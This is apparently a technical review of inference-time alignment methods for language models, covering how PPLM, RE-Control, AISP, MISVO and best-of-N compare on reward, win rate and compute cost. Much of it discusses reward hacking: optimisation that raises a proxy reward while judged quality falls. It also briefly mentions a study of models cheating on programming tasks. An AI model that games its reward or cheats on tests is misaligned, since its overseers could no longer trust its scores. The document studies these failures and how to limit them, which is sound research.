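A rising reward with a falling win rate is better evidence of a reward-model error. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports such a case with guided decoding, using Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. When the reward strongly influenced which tokens were chosen, its score rose, but GPT-4 judged fewer responses to be at least as good as the reference. This didn't happen when the reward's influence was weak. The paper distinguishes this from over-steering, in which the text degenerates and the reward falls too.

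The evidence from gradient steering is weaker. Pref-CTRL's margin loss alone raised Vicuna-7B's reward on HH-RLHF but lowered its win rates. Ashrafi and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, but only one of the three drops in win rate, 2.9 points, is larger than the standard error of roughly 2 points. For Hermes 3 on SHP, the margin loss lowered the reward but raised the win rate with two of the judges. Some of these differences are probably noise.

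In a comparison with DPO on HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, all three judges preferred DPO, even though RE-Control had the higher average reward (−5.41 against −5.59). This suggests that part of RE-Control's reward doesn't reflect anything the judges value. But DPO may also have learned to write more like the responses people preferred in the dataset, which would raise its win rate even if the reward model had no flaws.

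### Classifier scores and human judgements

Dathathri and colleagues had both people and a separate classifier judge sentiment, so their results show whether optimisation widens the gap between the two.

| Sentiment control | Correct, classifier (%) | Correct, human (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.2 | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| Gradients | 64.4 | 39.6 | 24.8 |
| Gradients, reranked | 78.8 | 73.7 | 5.1 |
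| CTRL | 96.6 | 76.7 | 19.9 |
| Fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, positive only | 77.8 | 26.7 | 51.1 |

The last row shows the GPT-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write positive text. The paper's summary table gives 13.3% for human judgement, but the detailed results give 26.7%. Annotators judged only positive texts from this model, and the summary figure is half the detailed one, apparently because the average counted the missing negative texts as failures.

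The corrected gap of 51 points may not be clear evidence that the fine-tuned model learned to exploit classifiers, because unsteered text already has a gap of 33 points. The classifier sorts texts into positive and negative, so about half of all neutral texts will match the target by chance, whereas annotators could reject both texts in a pair. The gap for unsteered text is probably even larger when the target is positive, because annotators judged very few such texts positive. Dathathri and colleagues don't give the classifier's result for those texts alone. If it was near 50%, most of the fine-tuned model's gap existed before any optimisation.

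PPLM's gradients narrowed the gap, so there is no sign that they fooled the separate classifier. But this is little evidence about the guide itself, because the table doesn't include the guide's own score, the score the gradients would have inflated.

### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest remedy is to stop early, as PPLM does when it ends the updates after 20 tokens. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the stopping point using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It finds the strength at which the average true score peaks. The true scores can come from a language-model judge or a reward model that takes too much compute to use every time.

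They apply it to best-of-N and to soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N responses with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At the best λ, score and quality are no longer correlated among the selected responses. Raising λ improves quality up to that point, because higher-scoring responses are still better on average, and reduces it beyond that point.

One test used a proxy deliberately made wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 samples or more, tuned soft selection raised the true reward by 10% compared with best-of-N. Another test used small proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning avoided over-optimisation in the cases where it appeared, but when the proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

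Soft selection helped less in a test on models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chose among 75 candidate actions with a verifier whose model of the robot's movements was wrong. Compared with always taking the top-scoring action, soft selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with one kind of error in the verifier's model, and from 47.8% to 52.2% with another.

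A cap on the score also limits optimisation. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reports that capping the reward lowered the average reward but led to more favourable verdicts from GPT-4 on the outputs at high strengths. With the tightest cap, increasing the strength no longer caused reward hacking. A cap would be easy to apply to gradient steering. Above the cap the score is flat, so its gradient is zero and the guide stops changing the hidden states. PRE-Control's target score has a similar effect, although its purpose is to control an attribute's intensity.

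In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) train a steering vector for Qwen3.5-27B on 108 examples, each of which stops affecting the vector once its loss reaches a target. With a stopping rule based on the total loss, training could keep lowering the loss on some examples until the model's output became incoherent. (The reward hacking in the title is cheating on programming tasks, not the exploitation of a guide.)

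Stopping early works only if the guide initially points in a useful direction. In the example with the misleading weight on h₂, even the first step lowered the true value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that developers need to both improve the reward model and limit optimisation, because weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward and even a better-shaped reward fails under excessive optimisation.

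### Training guides for better gradients

The best evidence on this remedy comes from image diffusion. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. In classifier guidance, the gradient of a classifier's score shifts each step toward a chosen class. As in text steering, the generator stays frozen and a separate model steers its intermediate states.

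A classifier trained only on finished pictures is a poor guide for a diffusion model. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained one to recognise whether a face was female and tested it on noisy pictures. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of the 400 steps that add noise. Its gradients also changed sharply between almost identical pictures, while those of a classifier trained on noisy pictures were much steadier.

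When Vaeth and colleagues had the diffusion model estimate the finished picture and gave that estimate to the classifier, the classifier was accurate again, but its gradients were still less steady than those of the noise-trained classifier. Averaging the gradients over many steps closed most of the remaining gap. *GradCheck* (2024) found that such techniques significantly improved the pictures. Averaging could help in text too, but a new word may make a direction from a few tokens ago wrong.

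Kawar and colleagues trained the guiding classifier on pictures altered to fool it. They added noise to a training picture, changed it along the classifier's gradient until the classifier got it wrong, and then trained the classifier to give the correct label. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this improved the FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, from 2.97 to 2.85. Without guidance it was 5.91. A measure of realism rose from 0.78 to 0.82, while a measure of variety fell from 0.59 to 0.56. People also preferred the pictures made with the new classifier. The improvement in FID is small compared with that from guidance itself, but the original classifier had already been trained on noisy pictures.

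This method is harder to apply to text because the correct reward may change. A slightly altered picture of a hen keeps its label, but an edit to a hidden state is supposed to change the response. For pre-logit edits, one could draw a token from the edited state, let the unmodified model finish the response, and train V on the resulting reward. This would provide the data RE-Control's training lacks, though it would require generating more responses. Gu and colleagues added noise to their critic's training in machine translation for a similar purpose.

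Pref-CTRL's regulariser is a less demanding change to training. Adding it to the margin loss raised both win rates and average reward for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. If the regulariser mainly prevented exploitation of the reward model, one would expect win rates to rise without a higher reward. The rise in both fits better with the regulariser making the value function more accurate.

The guide may also be less accurate where it is steep. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models were more accurate where the training gradient was small, and that favouring such regions improved win rates. Those gradients are with respect to the language model's weights, so the result may not hold for hidden states. If it does, RE-Control's raw gradients are a poor choice, because they produce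 the largest steps where V is steepest.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

Another approach is to estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several guides, which can be trained from different random starting points, and subtract it from their average score. In the earlier example, three guides might give h₂ weights of 10, −8 and 1. At h₂ = 1, these contribute an average of 1 with a standard deviation of about 7, so the adjusted contribution is about −6 and moving there would not raise the score. The guides would give h₁ similar weights because the training data cover it. A value function is small enough that training several is practical.

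*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that needs only one model:

adjusted score = score − κ √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

Here h is the reward model's internal representation of the response, Σ describes how such representations vary over ordinary responses, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. If h were a single number, the square root would be its size divided by its usual spread. For h = 1, the penalty would be κ if the usual spread is 1, and 100κ if it is 0.01. The length, KL and Fisher penalties in the previous section limit how far steering moves the language model. This penalty is more relevant to exploitation because it limits how far steering moves h outside its usual range, where the guide is less reliable.

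The paper uses the penalty in reinforcement learning, not steering. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar approach to best-of-N, on the view that over-optimisation comes from responses unlike those the reward model has seen. Khalaf and colleagues say earlier attempts, including ensembles, have had varied success. Value functions that learn from the same reward model will all learn its mistakes and agree on them, so their disagreement can reveal errors in value estimation but not in the reward model.

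### A separate judge

Only a measure that doesn't come from the reward model can reveal the reward model's errors. The measure should also work differently from the reward model, because similar models may share weaknesses. FID, for example, compares features extracted by an image classifier. Kawar and colleagues note that guidance gradients may also act as an attack on that classifier, improving FID without improving the pictures. Their survey of human raters is therefore more convincing than the change in FID.

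Language-model judges may share a reward model's preference for longer or more polite answers. A judge also becomes a less independent test if researchers use it to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, because the chosen settings may be the ones that benefit most from its errors. HedgeTune carries this risk when a language model supplies the scores it treats as true. A sound test would use one judge to choose the settings, then have people evaluate the result, or at least use a different judge and new prompts.

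## Compute cost, and how the method compares with its rivals

PPLM does nearly all its computation while the model is generating text. RE-Control moves most of the computation into training a guide beforehand, and best-of-N uses its compute to generate several responses, all but one of which it discards. A comparison that counts only one of these uses of compute can understate the total for any of the methods.

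### Operations per token

A forward pass needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Going back through the network to the activations costs about as much again. (Training also needs the gradient with respect to the weights, so its backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass.)

Each PPLM update takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole language model. With a word list, PPLM makes three updates per token, then runs one pass with the final edit and one through the unmodified model. That is equivalent to about eight forward passes, compared with one for normal generation. With a sentiment classifier, it makes ten updates, and the look-ahead adds another forward and backward pass to each, for a total of about 42.

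RE-Control backpropagates only through the value network. Vicuna-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, so a forward pass takes 13.4 billion operations per token. The value network has 34 million weights, so one gradient step takes about 0.13 billion operations, half to compute the score and half to compute the gradient. Thirty steps take about 4 billion operations, or 30% of a forward pass through Vicuna-7B. The 100 steps that Ashrafi and colleagues used would take about as many operations as one full forward pass.

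### Measured times

Kong and colleagues timed the methods on HH-RLHF, using a server with A100 graphics processors (GPUs).

| Inference time (hours) | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Prompting | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Fixed vector | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| RE-Control | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| Prefix-scored decoding | 32.13 | 48.13 |
| Decoding with the reward model | 47.43 | – |

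RE-Control took 42% longer than the unmodified model on Vicuna-7B, somewhat more than the estimate of 30%. On Falcon-7B it took 2.9 times as long, because the settings there used 200 steps per token. By the same calculation, those steps should have added the time of about one forward pass per token, but they added nearly two. The steps have to run one after another, and each is too small to keep a GPU busy, which probably explains the difference.

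Small differences in the table mean little. Falcon-7B finished 0.1 hours sooner with a fixed vector added than without one, even though adding a vector can't make a model faster. Shorter responses or ordinary variation in timing could account for the difference.

The times for guided decoding are harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues describe it as 20 times slower than RE-Control, but their figures give ratios of 25 to 56. They attribute the slowness to the repeated passes needed to score several candidate tokens. With a key-value cache, scoring ten candidates should take ten extra single-token passes, or eleven times the arithmetic of normal generation in total. But prefix-scored decoding took 54 times as long as the unmodified model on Vicuna-7B. Adding a short instruction to the prompt raised its time from 32 to 47 hours on Vicuna-7B and didn't raise it on Falcon-7B. Much of the slowness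 may therefore come from the software, for example from recomputing the text so far for every candidate.

### What the guide costs to train

RE-Control's inference times don't include the compute needed to build its guide, a value network. For HH-RLHF, Kong and colleagues generated one response of up to 128 tokens for each of 161,000 training prompts. These responses yield up to 20.6 million hidden states, which would take up 169 gigabytes if each were stored as 4,096 two-byte numbers. Training the value network for 100 passes over these states takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, one and a half times as many as generating the responses. The reward model also has to score every response. A new language model or a new reward model requires a new guide.

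Kanai and colleagues cite the compute needed to train a value function as a reason to avoid one, and note that the SHP guide needed 349,000 prompts. Their own method needs no training, but it generates and scores 1,024 responses for each test prompt. A test of 1,000 prompts therefore takes about a million responses, roughly three times as many as RE-Control needs to train its guide at one response per prompt. The training-free method uses much less compute than RE-Control for a few dozen prompts, but much more for a busy service.

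### Guided decoding with small models

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, three methods from 2020 and 2021, address the same tasks as PPLM without computing gradients during generation. Entesari and colleagues classify all three as guided decoding.

GeDi uses a small language model trained to write text that matches a label, such as "positive" or "negative". At each step, the program runs this model once with each label and compares the probabilities of the next token. Suppose the text so far is equally likely to be positive or negative, and "delicious" has a probability of 0.02 with the positive label and 0.005 with the negative one. By Bayes' rule, the text is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80%, likely to be positive if "delicious" comes next. Two forward passes through the small model give this figure for every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses it to reweight the large model's probabilities.

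FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled by whether the finished text had the attribute. During generation, it multiplies the probability of each likely next token by the classifier's prediction for the text with that token added. The classifier is a value function for a reward of 1 if the finished text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. FUDGE therefore used a value function to guide generation three years before RE-Control did, though without editing hidden states.

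DExperts fine-tunes two smaller language models, an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the opposite one. It adds the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

z̃ = z + α(z_expert − z_anti)

If both models assign a word the same probability, its logit doesn't change. Each token requires an extra forward pass through each of the two models.

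All three methods need training, unlike PPLM's word lists, but they avoid PPLM's repeated passes through the large model. They also need only the large model's token probabilities, so they could work with a service that returns those but keeps the model's activations private. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) notes that such methods mostly targeted attributes like topic and sentiment, and that researchers typically tested them on models the size of GPT-2.

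### Moving the cost into adapters

PPLM's extra computation matters less if the program does it only once. The dialogue system in Plug-and-Play Conversational Models trains an adapter for each style on PPLM's steered responses to only about 1,000 conversations. If each steered token takes 42 forward passes, generating those responses takes about as much compute as generating 42,000 ordinary ones. Once the adapter is trained, each further response takes almost the same compute as an unsteered one.

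With the adapter, a user can no longer change the strength of the steering or combine two attributes at will, as PPLM allows. The adapter also learns any faults in the steered text. Training an adapter in the same way would save little compute with RE-Control, whose steps add only 0.3 of a forward pass per token on Vicuna-7B. It would save far more with methods that generate hundreds of responses to each prompt.

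### Sampling perturbations instead of differentiating a guide

Kanai and colleagues' method, AISP (adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits), edits the same state as RE-Control but has no guide. It adds random noise to the pre-logit state, checks which noise led to good responses, and shifts the next round of noise toward it. For each token position t, the program keeps a mean perturbation uₜ, which starts at zero. It then repeats four steps:

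1. Draw 32 sets of perturbations, with each vₜ normally distributed around uₜ with variance σ².
2. Generate a response with each set, always choosing the most likely token.
3. Score each complete response with the reward model.
4. Replace uₜ with a weighted average of the 32 perturbations at that position.

The weight of response i, with reward rᵢ, is

wᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ/λ − ((1 − α)/σ²) Σₜ uₜ · vₜᵢ)

The second term restrains the perturbations, but the chosen values of α were between 0.999 and 0.99999, so the reward mostly determines the weight. With λ = 0.3, responses with rewards of −3.0, −2.7 and −2.4 would get weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. As λ approaches zero, the best response gets all the weight, and a single round becomes best-of-N, with noise in the hidden states making the responses differ.

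After 32 rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses. Always choosing the most likely token makes each response depend only on its perturbations, so perturbations similar to ones that scored well are likely to score well too. Kanai and colleagues found that sampling tokens at random instead made the results worse.

AISP is more closely related to gradient steering than it appears. With α = 1 and many samples, the average change in uₜ is

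σ² ∇ log E[exp(r/λ)]

where the gradient is with respect to uₜ. The method therefore climbs a gradient too, but estimates it from the rewards of finished responses. The estimate is very noisy, since 32 samples have to cover 128 positions with thousands of numbers each. In return, it can't exploit errors in a value function, because there is none. It can still exploit the reward model.

### One response against 1,024

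Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024 and RE-Control on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. The table gives average rewards from UltraRM, the same reward model the methods used for steering or selection.

| Average reward | Best-of-1,024 | AISP | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama-3-8B | −2.38 | −1.39 | −9.28 |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | −1.78 | −1.46 | −5.67 |
| SHP, Gemma-3-4B | −3.43 | −2.39 | −9.97 |
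| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B | −2.62 | −2.45 | −7.54 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | −3.08 | −2.86 | −4.43 |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma-3-4B | −2.60 | −2.18 | −9.00 |

AISP had the highest reward in every row, and its scores varied by only a few hundredths of a point between trials. The results were closer when GPT-4 compared the responses. On SHP with Llama-3-8B, it rated AISP's response better than best-of-1,024's in 51.3% of cases and worse in 42.0%. On HH-RLHF with the same model, each method won 41.0% of cases. Across all twelve combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, AISP won more often in nine, tied in two and lost in one. With three trials of 100 pairs each, most of the individual leads could be due to chance, but the overall pattern favours AISP.

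RE-Control's low scores are not surprising, because it generated only one response per prompt and did not use the reward model during the test. The other two methods generated 1,024 responses and kept the one that scored highest on the final measure.

At equal compute, RE-Control should be compared with best-of-1 or best-of-2, but none of these experiments does this. For Vicuna-7B on SHP, the gain from best-of-2 can be estimated roughly by assuming that rewards for the same prompt are normally distributed. The best of 1,024 responses would then be about 3.25 standard deviations above the average. In Kong and colleagues' test, best-of-1,024 scored −1.78 and the unmodified model scored −5.68, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The better of two responses would therefore gain about 0.7 points on average, compared with the 0.3 that RE-Control gained in its developers' own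 test.

If this is right, generating two responses and keeping the better one would raise the reward more than RE-Control does. The extra compute would be a second response and two passes through the reward model. Keeping the better of two responses might not raise the win rate as much, because RE-Control's win rate rose far more than one would expect from its small gain in reward.

Ashrafi and colleagues compared RE-Control's win rates with those of best-of-N, using Hermes 3 on HH-RLHF. With their three judges, best-of-N scored 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1%, while RE-Control scored 85.5%, 84.0% and 73.1%. They don't state N, so the relative compute of the two methods is unknown. They also tested CAST, which adds a fixed vector only when the prompt meets a condition. It scored 86.0%, 79.9% and 74.7%, beating RE-Control with two of the three judges, and it computes no gradients during generation.

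### Why RE-Control's results conflict

Three groups have measured RE-Control's reward on SHP with Vicuna-7B, all using UltraRM. Kong and colleagues got −5.38, Kanai and colleagues −5.67, and Ashrafi and colleagues −2.65. The last two differ by 3 points, ten times the improvement that Kong and colleagues attribute to the method.

In Kanai and colleagues' test, RE-Control seems to have had almost no effect. On 100 SHP prompts, they measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.172 for a whole response, or about 0.001 per token. AISP's was 90.6 with the settings used for Llama-3-8B. The reward they report for RE-Control on Vicuna-7B, −5.67, is almost identical to the −5.68 that Kong and colleagues report for the unmodified model. Kanai and colleagues tuned only what they call the learning rate of the value function, and took the other settings from RE-Control's code.

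On HH-RLHF, RE-Control steered far too strongly in four of the six combinations of language model and reward model. Diversity fell to between 0.35 and nearly zero, and coherence fell below 0.4. Three of the four used the Eurus reward model. Kanai and colleagues tried values of λ for Eurus that were hundreds of times larger than those for UltraRM, because the two reward models score on different scales. A value function trained on larger scores has steeper gradients, so RE-Control's raw-gradient steps move the hidden state much further. But the text didn't break down on SHP, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

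The starting points on Llama-3-8B also differed. Kong and colleagues report −4.64 on SHP without steering, while Kanai and colleagues got −9.28 with steering that hardly changed the model. The unsteered responses must have been much worse in Kanai and colleagues' test, perhaps because of the prompt format or the model version.

The high reward in Ashrafi and colleagues' test has several possible causes. They allowed 256 new tokens, twice as many as Kanai and colleagues, so fewer answers would have been cut off. They also took 100 steps of size 1 per token, compared with 50 in the original. They don't report the unmodified model's reward, so it isn't clear how much of the −2.65 comes from steering.

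Length can't explain everything, because the order is reversed on HH-RLHF. With Vicuna-7B, RE-Control scored −5.41 in Ashrafi and colleagues' tests and −4.43 in Kanai and colleagues'. Kanai and colleagues found that RE-Control's public code lacked the preprocessing step that removes this dataset's own response from the prompt, and they added it. Ashrafi and colleagues used the official code, and if they ran it unchanged, some prompts may have already contained an answer. The examples they published look normal, though, so this is a guess.

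These rewards are not comparable across papers. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, but they still depend on how well the researchers tuned RE-Control.

### Against DPO

The two comparisons with DPO also conflict. RE-Control won in Kong and colleagues' test and mostly lost in Ashrafi and colleagues'. Both groups trained DPO in nearly the same way, using LoRA matrices of rank 8 for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, about one pass through HH-RLHF. But Kong and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while Ashrafi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶. LoRA usually needs higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so Kong and colleagues' DPO model may have been undertrained.

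This seems a likely reason for the disagreement, although the reward models, response lengths and judges also differed. Training DPO at several learning rates in one setup would test it.

RE-Control saves less computation over DPO than its short inference times suggest. If a prompt and response together average 250 tokens, DPO takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to run the model and a reference copy over both responses in 160,000 pairs, with a backward pass through the model. RE-Control takes about half as many to generate and score 161,000 responses and train the value network. It also needs an existing reward model, which DPO doesn't. It uses less memory because it never backpropagates through the large model. After training, a DPO model generates text at the original speed, while RE-Control adds computation at every token.

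### Best-of-N at equal samples and equal time

Entesari and colleagues compared their method, MISVO, with AISP and best-of-N at equal numbers of samples. They used 256 samples per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. Their compute was limited, so they omitted RE-Control, which had done worse in earlier experiments.

One task was SHP, with 500 prompts and a small reward model. The other was MBPP+, a set of programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests the code passed. The table gives the average reward of the best response found. For AISP on MBPP+, it shows the better of two settings.

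| | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP reward, LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP reward, Gemma-3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP reward, Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP reward, Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ tests passed, LFM2.5-1.2B (%) | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| MBPP+ tests passed, Gemma-3-4B (%) | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| MBPP+ tests passed, Llama-3-8B (%) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

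Entesari and colleagues count MISVO as best in six of the seven settings, including a tie with best-of-N on the last row. Both steering methods beat best-of-N on SHP with all four models. AISP might have done better with more tuning, since its noise level and α were the same throughout, whereas Kanai and colleagues chose them separately for each combination.

The programming results are weaker evidence. The test had only 120 problems, and MISVO's scores varied by 1.4 to 2.7 points between random seeds, so leads of 2 to 4 points may not replicate. The program also used the unit tests to pick the best response. The figures therefore measure how well each method searches when correct tests are available, an easier task than writing correct code without them.

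Equal samples don't mean equal time. Entesari and colleagues timed ten SHP prompts on an H200 GPU, with 256 samples per prompt.

| | Best-of-256 | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, seconds per prompt | 24.4 | 43.3 | 49.3 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, peak memory (GB) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, seconds per prompt | 79.1 | 195.7 | 167.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, peak memory (GB) | 12.2 | 10.5 | 38.8 |

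Best-of-N is faster because it can generate all 256 responses at once, while the steering methods must finish one round of 16 before starting the next. In the time MISVO takes, best-of-N could generate about 500 responses. That doubling would raise the expected highest reward by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Best-of-N would close MISVO's lead of 0.59 points on LFM2.5-1.2B only if rewards for the same prompt had a standard deviation of nearly 3 points. MISVO would therefore probably keep some of its lead at equal time, but no one has tested this.

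MISVO's memory use comes partly from arrays with one entry per vocabulary token. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so storing a two-byte probability for each token at 512 positions in each of 16 responses takes 4.3 gigabytes. Entesari and colleagues suggest processing these arrays in smaller pieces but haven't tested this.

For AISP, Kanai and colleagues measured 7.75 seconds per round of 32 responses with Llama-3-8B on an A100, compared with 7.68 seconds for best-of-32, so updating the perturbations adds very little time. But the rounds run in sequence, and 32 of them take about four minutes to produce an answer of at most 128 tokens. Best-of-1,024, which generates the same number of responses, could run on 32 such GPUs and finish in about eight seconds. Kanai and colleagues reduce this disadvantage by processing several prompts together, which uses the GPU more efficiently,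 but the rounds for each prompt still run in sequence. The delay matters for a live chat and much less for generating training data overnight.

### Using the reward model's gradient directly

RE-Control differentiates a value function because a reward model can't reliably score an unfinished response. Another solution is to start with a finished response and revise all of it. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* does this with a method called SEA, which needs neither a value function nor separate edits at each token. Its target is the distribution

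p*(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

where p(y) is the original model's probability of response y, and r(y) is its reward. This has the same form as PPLM's use of Bayes' rule, with exp(r/λ) in place of the classifier's probability. If a model gives a response with reward 1 a probability of 10%, and the only alternative has reward 0, the target with λ = 0.3 gives the better response 76%.

SEA represents the response as continuous numbers instead of fixed tokens, and samples from the target distribution by Langevin dynamics. Each update moves along the gradient of log p(y) + r(y)/λ and adds a little random noise. Nguyen and colleagues combined the same three terms (the two gradients and the noise) to generate images.

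The approach avoids training a guide and any errors the guide would make in its predictions. But each update requires a backward pass through the full reward model. UltraRM, for example, has 13 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as RE-Control's value network.
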